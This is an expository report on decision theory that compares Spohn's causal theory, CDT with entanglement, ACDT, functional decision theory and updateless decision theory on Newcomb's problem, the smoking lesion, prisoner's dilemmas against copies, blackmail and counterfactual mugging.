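The rule has an awkward consequence in the smoking gene case if the agent's graph omits the gene, perhaps because nobody has discovered it. The gene causes both the desire to smoke and the cancer, and the desire comes first, so the rule gives an arrow from the desire to the cancer. The graph is then the same as if the desire itself caused cancer. Removing the decision node leaves a shadow arrow from smoking to cancer, so the agent abstains for no benefit.

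To avoid this mistake, the agent needs a graph that includes every common cause of her decision and the outcomes she cares about. Spohn recognises the general difficulty. On his account, causal relations are always relative to a chosen set of variables, and only a graph of everything, which nobody could construct, would settle them permanently. An ACDT agent faces the same difficulty with the lesion, though its problem arises from statistics, while that of Spohn's agent arises from an incomplete causal graph.

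### An agent committed all along

The agent in the toxin puzzle has an evening to decide, but in Newcomb's problem she often hears about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them. Her decision then seems to come too late to influence the prediction, and without that influence there is no shadow arrow.

Spohn replies that an agent who starts deliberating late can still have been decided all along. Most people believe there are no polar bears in Africa, although they have never considered the question. Similarly, someone who thinks about the boxes may discover that her rationality had already committed her to taking only one. The predictor presumably foresaw her choice by observing how consistently rational she was. Spohn concedes that this part of his account may be weak, but insists that no other part is.

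Spohn's comparison with polar bears doesn't establish as much as he needs. A person's other beliefs already settle her answer to whether there are polar bears in Africa. For the boxes, Spohn relies on the agent's rationality to settle the answer, but the two sides disagree about whether rationality favours one box. A two-boxer could equally claim that her rationality had always committed her to taking both.

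Spohn's theory also leaves it unclear what the agent can still decide. If deliberation only reveals an earlier commitment, she can't create the commitment by deliberating. If she finds that she had no commitment when the predictor made the forecast, she is deciding after the forecast, and Spohn's method tells her to take both boxes. Spohn has given a reason to be the sort of person who one-boxes, which most causal theorists already accept, and a reason for such a person to regard her act as rational, but he has not given everyone who faces the boxes a reason to take only one.

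Timing matters in Armstrong's game too. If a player decides on a word before the predictor makes a forecast, there is a shadow arrow from her word to the forecast, so she sees that she should leave. If she decides after the forecast, there is no such arrow, and she keeps playing, like the CDT agent, however often she loses.

Spohn's method fits Parfit's hitchhiker better, because the traveller can decide in the desert, before the driver judges whether he will pay. The two decisions have the same values as under rule A, so he decides to pay. But he no longer has to calculate those values as if he hadn't reached town, because he hasn't reached it yet when he decides. As with the toxin, he then has to keep to his decision.

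### Whether the theory is still CDT

Some readers worry that Spohn's theory is CDT in name only. He answers that every arrow in his reflexive graphs is an ordinary causal arrow and that he gives no weight to correlations such as the one between smoking and the gene. He also denies that two-boxing can define CDT, because Eells's theory recommends two-boxing and philosophers classify that theory as evidential.

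If CDT is only a method for calculating with a given graph, Spohn has a good case. His agent cuts the arrows into her act and maximises expected utility, as any CDT agent does, but with a different graph. However, Spohn also describes a more substantial principle as characteristic of CDT, that whatever is causally independent of an act is also probabilistically independent of it. He agrees that the choice of boxes does not physically influence the prediction, yet in his smaller graph the prediction's probability varies with the choice. He can keep the principle only by counting a shadow arrow as a causal dependence relative to the variables in that graph. Causal theorists who care about what an act actually brings about have little reason to accept this.

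In 2012, Spohn's theory also lacked a general rule for problems with several decisions, in which the agent may expect her beliefs or desires to change. He wrote of this rule, "I don't know, and I think nobody knows." Spohn (2025) proposes a new rule in *Reflective choice*, arguing that sophisticated choice, in which an agent plans around what she predicts she will later choose, does not deal with such changes adequately. Newcomb's problem and the toxin puzzle each contain only one decision, so the earlier argument about them doesn't depend on the new rule.

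### Decisions that influence one another

The same approach gives Spohn a new account of cooperation. Game theorists usually assume that if two players choose independently, neither choice is evidence about the other. Spohn calls this a fallacy, because two acts can have a common cause even when neither influences the other. People's states of mind nearly always affect one another before anyone acts.

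Spohn therefore proposes "dependency equilibria", in which each player maximises expected utility conditional on their own choice, and the players' choices may be correlated. In the prisoner's dilemma between people who reason alike, a player who expects the choices to match 99% of the time does far better by cooperating. Mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium, though not a Nash equilibrium. Spohn adds that players are always free to make themselves independent of each other, which returns them to the Nash equilibrium, or to keep a dependence that benefits them both.

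### Causal decision theory with entanglement

Causal decision theory with entanglement, or CDT+E, gives a different explanation of why such choices match. Its proposers wanted to make TDT more rigorous while keeping as much of CDT as possible. The word "entanglement" comes from physics, where measurements of two particles can be correlated because of an earlier interaction. Similarly, CDT+E's proposers think the agent and the predictor's model of it are correlated because the predictor examined the agent before making a forecast.

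They treat an agent as a function that takes a set of beliefs and a decision problem and returns an action. Two agents, a₁ and a₂, are entangled over a problem d if

a₁(b, d) = a₂(b, d) for every set of beliefs b.

So if the agents act differently in this problem, the difference must come from their beliefs. The agents can have different beliefs, and the definition doesn't require any signal between them.

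A CDT+E agent looks for a proof that the equation holds. It compares the structure of the two programs to see whether they are identical apart from their variable names. It doesn't have to run either program, so it avoids an endless regress in which each agent simulates the other simulating it. The proposal uses Coq, software that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the basic properties of the relation.

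Those properties make entanglement an equivalence relation. Every agent is entangled with itself. If a₁ is entangled with a₂, then a₂ is entangled with a₁. And if a₂ is also entangled with a₃, then so is a₁. The relation therefore sorts all the logical nodes in a graph into separate classes. The agent finds the class that contains its own decision and evaluates an action x by setting every member at once:

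value of x = E[U | do(N₁ = x, …, Nₖ = x)]

This simple form assumes that the members share the relevant beliefs. If they don't, the agent has to account for each member acting on its own beliefs. Otherwise the calculation is ordinary CDT with several nodes set together.

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs a copy of the agent's program. The agent proves that its choice and the copy's come from the same function, so it compares only the cases in which the two choices match. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, so the agent one-boxes. It also cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if it can prove that its opponent has the same decision function, and defects otherwise.

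### When the agent finds no proof

Failing to prove that two agents are entangled doesn't show that they will choose differently. Programs written in different ways can compute the same function, and no general procedure can recognise every such pair. The proposers accept that a better agent would try to prove either that it is entangled with its opponent or that it isn't.

CDT+E has a further difficulty with most predictors, because they do not run the agent's program. Suppose a person forecasts choices from an interview and is right 99% of the time. The agent cannot prove that the predictor's function is identical to its own, because it isn't, so CDT+E as its proposers define it takes both boxes. They suggest that a later version could give entanglement a probability. If the agent gave a probability e to the predictor's running its program, and otherwise treated the prediction as independent,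 it would take one box whenever e was above 0.1%. This threshold is nearly the same as ACDT's, and is low for the same reason. But the extension would still not cover a forecaster who the agent knows is using another method.

### Weak and strong entanglement

The definition above describes weak entanglement, which requires the agents to match only on the problem they face. Strong entanglement requires them to match on every problem and for every set of beliefs. It is closer to the idea of one agent existing in several places, and it allows copies that face different problems to coordinate.

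Strong entanglement is easily broken, however. Suppose two agents reason identically about the prisoner's dilemma, but one likes chocolate and the other hates it. Because they would answer a problem about dessert differently, they are not strongly entangled, so they defect, although their taste in chocolate has nothing to do with the dilemma. Under the weak version, they can cooperate. In counterfactual mugging, where a predictor asks for payment after a lost coin toss, an agent pays under the strong version but refuses under the weak one.

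The proposers hoped to find a definition under which the agent would both cooperate in the dilemma and pay after the coin toss. One attempt requires two agents who face different problems to match on both problems. Matching in this sense is not transitive, so it does not produce distinct classes. Suppose agent A faces problem 1, B faces problem 2 and C faces problem 3. If A and B match on problems 1 and 2, and B and C match on problems 2 and 3, A and C may still give different answers to problems 1 and 3. B would then belong with A and with C, but A and C would not belong together, so the agent would have no single class of nodes to set.

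### Where the logical nodes come from

A larger gap, which the proposers acknowledge, is that CDT+E sorts logical nodes already in the graph but has no method for adding them. Someone has to notice that the predictor is running a decision function, represent it as a node, and supply the code in a form the agent can compare with its own. These steps are most of what it takes to solve Newcomb's problem. Without them, the agent has only an ordinary causal graph and takes both boxes. TDT has the same gap. The proposers had also not programmed a CDT+E agent, so their claims about how it would behave are based on argument rather than tests.

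Spohn and ACDT need different information:

| | What the agent starts with | How it gets the link |
|---|---|---|
| Spohn's theory | A causal graph that includes its decision, the decision's effects and any common causes | It removes the decision node |
| CDT+E | A graph that includes other agents' decision functions and their code | It proves that the functions are the same |
| ACDT | An ordinary causal graph, with experience or suitable prior beliefs | It finds that a graph with the link fits better |

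Suppose a predictor has been right 99% of the time by some unknown method. An ACDT agent can use this track record if it has learned that other players' results are evidence about its own case. A CDT+E agent can't use the record without the predictor's code. Spohn's agent has to know whether the forecast came from her decision or from an earlier cause of it, and she can't learn this from the record alone.

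CDT+E and Spohn's theory can have an advantage over ACDT in a problem that occurs only once. If the agent knows that the predictor is running its program, CDT+E gives it the link and the link's strength before it sees any results. An agent with Spohn's graph can likewise work out what to do from a description of the brain scanner. An ACDT agent can use the same facts only if its priors already connect them to a link.

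The theories that derive their links also handle the smoking lesion more easily than ACDT does. A lesion does not compute a decision from beliefs, so a CDT+E agent never considers whether it is entangled with one. Spohn's agent adds no shadow arrow to the lesion because her decision does not cause the lesion. An ACDT agent may have to scan itself on many evenings before it concludes that its decision has no link to the lesion.

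An ACDT agent could use Spohn's restriction and consider links only to things that its decision might influence directly. This would exclude the lesion and the termites before the agent had any data, whereas Armstrong's narrower version, which permits links to the choice's former parents, still allows a link to the lesion. To apply Spohn's restriction, the agent would need to represent its own decision in the graph and know roughly when it made that decision. If it knew only that the predictor was usually right, it could not tell whether the restriction allowed a link to the prediction.

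## Comparison with functional decision theory

Spohn's agent can link her choice to a forecast only if she decided before the forecast was made. Functional decision theory (FDT) has no such condition, because an FDT agent treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function rather than as an event with a date. The function gives the same output for the same input whenever and wherever something computes it. FDT and ACDT agree about Newcomb's problem and cases involving exact copies, but an FDT agent starts with the links that an ACDT agent has to learn.

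### The decision function as a node

A decision function takes an agent's beliefs, goals and observations and returns an action. The agent's brain computes it, and a copy of the agent or a predictor's model may compute it too. Yudkowsky and Soares say these systems "subjunctively depend" on the function, meaning they would all behave differently if its output were different.

Subjunctive dependence is broader than causation. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, what she writes depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. Two calculators at opposite ends of the universe, built by species that discovered arithmetic independently, can also depend subjunctively on the same sum, although neither affects the other. Correlation alone does not establish subjunctive dependence. The Paris calculator and one in Tokyo may both happen to be pink, but the Tokyo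 one would still be pink if the Paris one were green.

Yudkowsky and Soares turn this idea into a formula much like CDT's. With F as the name of the logical node, it is:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E[V | do(F(P, G, x) = a)]

- **P** is the agent's probability distribution, which covers the outputs of functions as well as physical events.
- **G** is her graph of what depends on what, logically as well as causally.
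- **x** is what she has observed.
- **a** is one of her options, and **argmaxₐ** picks the option that makes the expression after it largest.
- **V** is the utility of the outcome, and **E** is its expected value.
- **F(P, G, x)** is the node for the output of her decision function, given those beliefs and observations.
- **do** means cutting the arrows into that node and setting its value, as before.

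The graph contains a node for the calculation that the agent is using the graph to perform. This is harmless because the agent needs only a variable for the output and doesn't have to know its value in advance.

In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from F, the output of the agent's decision function, to both the choice and the prediction. Setting F therefore gives each option the same value as EDT does, and the FDT agent takes one box. In the smoking lesion problem, F has an arrow to smoking but none to the lesion, so the agent smokes. CDT's formula conditions on the observation x, but in FDT's formula x only determines which node the agent sets. An FDT agent can therefore pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker and refuse to pay for the termite letter.

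FDT developed from timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky set out in a 2010 paper. Yudkowsky and Soares credit that paper with the earlier argument about binding commitments. Like FDT, TDT adds a logical node to a causal graph, and its agent chooses as if she controlled every copy and simulation of her computation. But a TDT agent updates on her observations before she compares her options. An FDT agent uses her observations only to identify the node.

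### Playing against an exact copy

The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy shows the difference from ACDT most clearly. With the payoffs used earlier, the agent receives:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent defects, as before. An FDT agent draws a single node for her decision function, with arrows to both her choice and her copy's. The two choices therefore always match, so she compares the $1,000,000 she gets if both cooperate with the $1,000 she gets if both defect, and she cooperates. She does this even at their first meeting, with no record of how the copy behaves. She defects against a CDT agent, because its choice comes from a different function.

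An ACDT agent has to consider a graph without a link to the copy's choice and another with one. Suppose that it gives the two graphs even odds, has uniform priors about the unknown rates, averages over the graphs and judges each round on its own. The copy has the same priors and the same record, so it always makes the same choice. Their first four rounds go as follows:

| Round | Probability of a link | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Both players |
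|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | Defect |
| 2 | 50% | $416,667 | $334,333 | Cooperate |
| 3 | 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 | Cooperate |
| 4 | 67% | $700,000 | $423,222 | Cooperate |

In the first round, the agent does not know whether the copy will match its choice or do the opposite, so it defects for the extra $1,000. The copy also defects, so the agent now expects less from defecting, but it still knows nothing about what follows cooperation. It then tries cooperating, and continues because the copy cooperates too. Learning costs each player $999,000, all in the first round. An agent that acts on the more probable graph, and breaks ties in favour of CDT's graph, would defect forever, just as it would keep taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

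With a suitable prior, the agent can cooperate without first learning from experience that its choice and its copy's are linked. Suppose it gives probability q to a graph in which the copy always matches its choice, and otherwise treats the copy's choice as independent. It should then cooperate at the first meeting if q is above 0.1%. Being told that the opponent runs the same program could easily raise q that far, but only if the agent's priors treat such statements as evidence of a link. CDT with entanglement could get the link from a proof that the programs are the same. An FDT agent gets it from its graph, which someone has to draw correctly.

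### A copy that is only 90% similar

Now suppose the other player's choice matches the agent's with 90% probability, whichever option she takes. Cooperating is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000, or $900,000. Defecting is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000, or $101,000. An FDT agent who attributes the match to a shared function still cooperates, and she breaks even at the same accuracy as EDT does in Newcomb's problem.

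With other payoffs, the players must be more similar for an FDT agent to cooperate. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) gives each player 7 for mutual cooperation and 4 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets 1. If the players' choices match 80% of the time, the expected payoff is 5.8 for cooperating and 5.2 for defecting. The two are equal at 75%, so an FDT agent defects if the choices match less often than that.

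The 90% figure has to describe how the other player's choice varies with the agent's. Two strangers who each independently cooperate 95% of the time will make the same choice in 90.5% of their games. Yet neither has a reason to cooperate, because the other is just as likely to cooperate whatever the first one does. It is also not enough for the two programs to share 90% of their code, since the remaining 10% might include the part that makes the decision.

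An ACDT agent that has tried both cooperating and defecting can tell a near-copy from a stranger by comparing how often the other player cooperates in each case. It needs more evidence than with an exact copy, because a near-copy sometimes chooses differently. If the agent cooperates in five rounds and defects in five, and the other player makes the same choice in all ten, the evidence favours a link between their choices by 77 to 1, as in Newcomb's problem. If the other player cooperates once when the agent defects, the ratio is only about 13 to 1.

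Repeated play with an imperfect copy can also be harder for an FDT agent. After their moves differ once, the two players remember different games, so they no longer give the function the same input. The agent then has to judge whether the difference matters.

### Where each theory intervenes

MacDermott and colleagues compare the theories using "mechanised" causal graphs. These give each ordinary variable a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how that ordinary variable depends on its parents. The mechanism of the agent's choice is her policy. In Newcomb's problem, the policy influences her choice directly and influences the prediction through the prediction's mechanism.

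In this graph, an EDT agent observes her choice and a CDT agent sets it. Each gets the same result as in the simpler graph with a predisposition. An FDT agent sets the policy, which changes both the choice and the prediction.

An agent who sets her policy will one-box even if she uses an ordinary causal graph, because what she is like physically influences a predictor who studies her. When she plays against a copy, however, the shared source code physically causes both players' policies, so changing one player's policy doesn't change the other's. MacDermott and colleagues therefore give the FDT agent a logical graph, with an arrow from her policy to the copy's.

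They also separate "updateful" theories, whose agents condition on what they have observed, from "updateless" ones, whose agents do not. This gives six theories:

| Theory | What the agent does | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Observes the choice | One box | Two boxes | Cooperates |
| CDT | Sets the choice | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defects |
| Updateful FDT | Sets the choice in a logical graph | One box | Two boxes | Cooperates |
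| Updateless EDT | Observes the policy | One box | One box | Cooperates |
| Updateless CDT | Sets the policy | One box | One box | Defects |
| FDT | Sets the policy in a logical graph | One box | One box | Cooperates |

MacDermott and colleagues do not discuss ACDT, so this comparison is the report's own. Of the six theories, updateful FDT is the closest to ACDT. They suggest building its graph by reversing the arrow between policy and choice, so that the choice affects the policy. Armstrong's narrower version of ACDT permits the same reversal. MacDermott and colleagues also note that updateful FDT resembles Spohn's theory, which likewise has an arrow from the choice to the prediction.

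Where ACDT fits among the six rows depends on how the agent treats observations. The formula for updateful FDT sets the choice and then conditions on observations, as rule B does, so an ACDT agent that follows rule B belongs in the updateful FDT row and takes both transparent boxes. An agent that follows rule A matches none of the rows, because it takes one box, as an FDT agent does, but still updates on anything not linked to its choice.

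MacDermott and colleagues expect updateful FDT to differ from EDT in XOR blackmail. According to the earlier calculation for rule B, however, an agent using their formula pays when it receives the letter, as an EDT agent does. An agent with the same graph would refuse only if it followed rule A.

### Supposing a different output

To compare her options, an FDT agent has to ask what would follow if her decision function had a different output. But the function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If the output is "one box", supposing that it is "two boxes" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 does not equal 7336. Such suppositions are called logical counterfactuals, and FDT has no general account of them.

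Yudkowsky and Soares first consider an operator that would update the agent's beliefs as if any chosen mathematical statement were true. They don't know how to define such an operator, so they make the graph an input to the theory. Pearl showed how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has a comparable method for logical ones. Yudkowsky and Soares call finding one perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. MacDermott and colleagues go further, saying we can't yet explain even in principle how an FDT agent could find out what she needs to know.

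The problem remains if the agent instead imagines using a different function, an option Yudkowsky and Soares also considered. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecast the output of her actual function, so she must also imagine that the forecast changed to match the replacement. To do that, she needs to know what would happen if her actual function had behaved differently, which is the original question.

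Proponents of functional decision theory point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. This comparison helps justify an agent's reasoning about different outputs of her decision procedure while she is still working out what to do. It helps less once she knows the output, since mathematicians don't treat a statement they have disproved as an open possibility.

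A graph drawn by hand can determine the agent's decision before the agent calculates anything. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, an agent would value being fit at $1,000,000 but needs a few dozen visits to the gym, each of which she dislikes as much as losing $1,000. Suppose she needs 40. If one node controls her choice every week, going is worth $960,000 overall, so she goes. If each week has its own node, today's visit won't make her fit, so she stays home. FDT has no rule for how similar two weeks must be to share a node.

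*On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018), a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, develops this difficulty further. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. FDT recommends one-boxing, so supposing in this way that it recommends two-boxing would imply both that box B is empty and that it contains a million dollars. An agent therefore needs a way to suppose a falsehood without accepting everything it implies.

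Schwarz also doubts that an FDT agent's beliefs would still obey the laws of probability, since she would be certain of both basic arithmetic and something that arithmetic rules out. This threatens Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT falls under a theorem by James Joyce that derives expected-utility maximisation from constraints on preference and belief.

He asks why the agent can't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box. This could be true of somebody, so supposing it raises no logical difficulty. It would also work in Newcomb's problem, where what the agent is like influences the forecast. It may fail against a copy for the same reason as updateless CDT, because supposing something about herself doesn't automatically change the copy.

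An ACDT agent avoids logical counterfactuals, because its links are ordinary hypotheses that it can test by making different choices. But this doesn't solve FDT's problem of recognising a shared function in an unfamiliar case.

### Blackmail and procreation

Schwarz also rejects some of FDT's advice. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to reveal a secret that would ruin the agent unless she pays $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and the agent knows she will never face another such threat. An FDT agent may refuse, because people who refuse are rarely threatened. Schwarz thinks refusing is insane, because the agent is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

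Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar case in which the demand is $1,000 and exposure would cost $1,000,000. The blackmailer sends the threat only if she predicts payment. If she wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so the FDT agent refuses. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average and the agent would pay. If the demand were $1, the agent would refuse only if the error rate were below one in a million.

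A commenter on Schwarz's post made much the same point in 2022, arguing that an FDT agent will pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. Schwarz replied that the blackmailer could be reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing to pay even $1. The calculation supports this, but only if the blackmailer is extraordinarily reliable.

Another reply, from a LessWrong user called dxu, is that the person reading the threat might exist only in the blackmailer's forecast, and that this person's decision determines whether they do. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. Dxu's reply is somewhat persuasive if the blackmailer forecasts by running a detailed simulation, since the simulated person might be just as sure of being real, but it is not very persuasive if the blackmailer judges people by their reputation.

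The objection also applies to ACDT. If the agent has linked its choice to the blackmailer's prediction and follows rule A, it compares the same $900 and $1,000 and refuses to pay. If it follows rule B instead, it takes the threat as given and pays. An agent that hasn't made the link also pays, and to test the link it would have to refuse and risk ruin.

In Schwarz's second case, a man is deciding whether to have a child. He knows having one would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, he would probably not have been born. FDT therefore recommends having a child, while a CDT agent stays childless and has a better life.

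The 2022 commenter objected that the father's choice can't have been the same, because the father's own existence didn't depend on it in the same way. Schwarz replied that the son merely has reason to believe the choices were the same. The son's reasoning depends on whether one node controls both men's decisions. If the father had no such belief about his own father, the two men gave the function different inputs. FDT does not specify whether this difference is large enough to require separate nodes.

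### Evolution and shared goals

Topper tried to show that FDT agents do better by having them compete with other types in a simulation. He used 10,000 players, divided equally among FDT agents, unconditional cooperators, and defectors, which stood for CDT agents. In each generation, the program paired players at random 100 times to play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7, 4, 10 and 1. Each player received a signal of the other's type that was right 90% of the time. High scorers were more likely to reproduce and low scorers to die, and a few players changed type at random.

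FDT agents cooperated when the signal identified another FDT agent and otherwise defected. In the first generation, their expected payoff was 6.8 per game, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and they came to dominate the population. If the signal was right 60% of the time or less, they always defected and did no better than the defectors. At about 65% accuracy, they became dominant. When defectors began with a majority of about nine to one, FDT agents still took over eventually, but only if players sometimes changed type.

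These results show that agents can score higher by cooperating with recognisable copies, but not that they can work out for themselves who their copies are, because Topper programmed the FDT agents to assume that others with the same signal would make the same choice. The program also included no impostors, players who send the FDT signal but always defect. An impostor would average 9.4 against an FDT agent, whereas FDT agents average 6.7 against each other, so impostors could spread until FDT agents stopped trusting the signal. Topper also acknowledges that FDT agents oddly defect after a mistaken signal even when every player is an FDT agent and they know what type the other player must be.

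Schwarz had already suggested that evolution could instead produce cooperation by shaping what agents care about. Suppose each player in the copy's dilemma values the other's money as much as her own. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth $2,000,000 to her and defecting $1,001,000. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth $1,001,000 and defecting $2,000. Cooperating is better in both cases, so a CDT agent with these values cooperates. An agent proud enough to prefer ruin to paying would also deter blackmailers. The 2022 commenter objected that this changes the agent's goals to make up for a bad way of pursuing them.

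Changing what agents care about doesn't help when they already want the same thing. In a case that Schwarz developed with another commenter in 2022, three pilots fly a plane by majority vote, using the same data. There is a tiny chance that cosmic rays have impaired one of them. If so, the plane should divert to the nearest airport; otherwise, it should continue.

A CDT pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree. Since they have the same data, disagreement suggests that one of them is impaired, so she votes to divert. The others reason the same way, so the plane diverts even when all three are well. Schwarz found this verdict perplexing and said the case would be relatively easy to set up. An FDT pilot votes to continue if she regards the three votes as outputs of one function. An ACDT pilot would also vote to continue, once she had learned that healthy pilots vote alike.

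## Comparison with updateless decision theory

An FDT agent asks what would follow if its decision function gave a certain output for the observation it has made. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) compares whole policies, each of which gives an action for every observation it might make. It ranks the policies by the beliefs it held before it observed anything, so its observation determines which part of the best policy it carries out but doesn't change the ranking. UDT and ACDT can give the same answers to all of Armstrong's problems up to this point, but they give different answers to counterfactual mugging, in which an agent can gain only in a situation that it already knows did not arise.

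### Dai's algorithm

Wei Dai set out updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), before it had that name. He describes the agent as a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. The world is another program that runs S. Since the agent may not know which program the world is, it considers a list of candidates and works out how each would run if S returned Y on input X.

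McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of an output as

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E).

Here E is a possible history of all the candidate programs, and U(E) is its utility. M(X, Y, E) is the probability of E if S returned Y on input X. The sum covers every possible E, and the agent returns the Y with the highest total. Dai uses X to identify the output the agent is considering, not as evidence against worlds in which the agent would have received a different input.

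This first version, UDT1, chooses one output at a time, which can cause trouble when several copies of the agent receive different inputs. Suppose one copy sees the number 1 and another sees 2, and each wins $10 only if they choose different letters, A or B. Neither copy can tell whether A or B is better until it knows what the other will do.

Dai's revised version, UDT1.1, evaluates complete policies. A policy f assigns an output to every input, and its value is

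EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E).

The example has four policies, two of which give the copies different letters. Both copies can settle on the same one of these two policies by using the same tie-breaking rule, so that one copy chooses A and the other chooses B.

A UDT agent can still learn from experience. In one of Dai's examples, an agent predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn with five red and five white balls, and accurate probabilities earn a higher score. The best policy gives red a probability of 5/10 on the first draw and 4/9 on the second if the first ball was red. A Bayesian who updated would give the same probabilities. The agent's prediction after a red ball affects its score only when the first ball is red, so in choosing that prediction it can ignore the draws that begin with white.

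### How UDT differs from FDT

FDT's formula also leaves out the observation when it assigns probabilities, but it sets the output for one observation at a time, as UDT1 does. The FDT agent that MacDermott and colleagues describe sets her whole policy, so she is closer to a UDT1.1 agent. To represent the world, an FDT agent needs a graph with a node for her decision function, while a UDT agent needs candidate world programs and the function M.

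UDT shares FDT's problem with logical counterfactuals. M has to give probabilities for what would happen if S returned an output that it does not actually return. Dai attributes these probabilities to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" but leaves open how it should work.

In a footnote to *ACDT*, Armstrong treats FDT as closer to TDT than to UDT because FDT was still somewhat undefined. TDT agents update on their observations before they compare options. Whether FDT resembles UDT depends on whether the agent has already updated the probability distribution P on her observations. If she has, she ignores the possibilities they rule out, as a TDT agent does.

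### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov introduced this problem in *Counterfactual Mugging*, which *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 19 March 2009, about five months before Dai's post. Omega, a predictor known to be honest, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The agent learns about the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails, and it will never meet Omega again.

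| | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss | Value once tails is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A UDT agent pays because it compares the figures in the third column, not the fourth, even after learning that the coin landed tails. A CDT agent refuses because paying cannot cause it to receive the $10,000. An EDT agent also refuses because paying would not be evidence that the coin had landed heads.

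Dai represents the problem, with heads and tails swapped, as a short program that runs once for each side of the coin. In the run where Omega asks for money, the program calls S and deducts $100 if S returns "give $100". In the other run, it calls Omega's prediction of S and adds $10,000 if that prediction is "give $100". An agent that has been asked for money knows which run it is in, but it still can't ignore the other run because its output is logically connected to Omega's prediction.

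Paying is the better policy even if Omega predicts only slightly better than chance. If Omega is right with probability a, the policy of paying adds (2a − 1) × $5,000 to the average reward and costs $50 on average, so it is better whenever a exceeds 50.5%.

### Why another link does not help

An ACDT agent refuses to pay because it knows that the coin landed tails. It could add an accurate link from its choice to Omega's prediction, as it does in Newcomb's problem, but the prediction affects its payoff only if the coin landed heads. The agent gives heads a probability of zero whether it updates before setting its choice (rule A) or afterwards (rule B), so it values paying at −$100 and refusing at $0.

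In Parfit's hitchhiker, rule A led the traveller to pay because changing his choice in the graph also changed the driver's forecast and whether the traveller reached town. In counterfactual mugging, Omega's prediction does not affect the coin, so the agent has no reason to recompute how it landed.

Armstrong considers an arrow from the choice in the tails branch to Omega's behaviour in the heads branch, but this doesn't help either. The agent has no choice to make if the coin lands heads, and if it lands tails, the heads branch is only something that might have happened.

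A link from the agent's choice to the coin itself could change the answer under rule A. An agent that believed paying made heads more likely would recompute the toss and might pay. But experience doesn't support such a link, because the agent makes this choice only when the coin has landed tails, so it sees tails whether it pays or refuses.

### Learning that payers do better

Armstrong describes two ways to make an ACDT agent pay. In the first, the agent meets Omega often and notices that agents who pay after tails receive money after heads. Over 100 tosses with 50 heads, an agent that always pays gains $495,000 (50 × $10,000 − 50 × $100), while an agent that always refuses gains nothing. With enough such evidence, an ACDT agent could link paying to being rewarded. Armstrong calls this approach "a bit too much of a hack, even for a hack-y method".

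The evidence is also about a different problem. A single toss lands either heads or tails, so nobody can observe both a payment and a reward on the same toss, only that payments in some rounds are correlated with rewards in others. If Omega bases later predictions on earlier payments, each payment helps to cause the later rewards, and even a CDT agent that looks far enough ahead will pay. If Omega reads the agent's disposition anew in each round, the agent may learn an acausal link between its current choice and its rewards in other rounds. In both cases, the agent pays for the sake of rounds it might still win.

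An agent that understands this will stop paying once it knows it is in the last round. Nesov's agent is in that position from the start, since it expects no further rounds. Experience could make it pay only if it applied the link it had learned to a case where the reward could no longer arrive.

### Attaching the links to a policy

Armstrong prefers his second repair, in which the agent cuts the arrows into its policy, or into its code, and adds the new links from there. The policy "pay after tails" then determines both what the agent does if the coin lands tails and what Omega predicts if it lands heads. Before the toss, this policy has an expected value of $4,950, while refusing has an expected value of zero.

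Changing the node leads the agent to pay only if it also keeps the coin at its original odds. If it updates on tails and then compares the two policies, paying is worth −$100 again. Armstrong doesn't separate these two changes, but MacDermott and colleagues do, by distinguishing what an agent sets from whether it conditions on its observations.

Ignoring the coin is difficult for ACDT because the agent is supposed to learn from its past observations which graph is correct. It therefore needs a rule for when to use an observation and when to ignore it, as it must with the coin.

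The agent can avoid drawing this line by treating its whole history as part of the input to its policy. Let r be a record of past rounds, and let w(G) be the prior probability of graph G. If the agent's response to r matters only when r occurs, it can rank each response d by

Σ w(G) × Pr(r | G) × E_G[U | r, do(D = d)].

A Bayesian who updates on r divides each w(G) × Pr(r | G) by the overall probability of r. This divisor is the same for every response, so she ranks the responses in the same order as an updateless agent does. The updateless agent therefore acts as if it had learned which links are real, although it never changes its prior.

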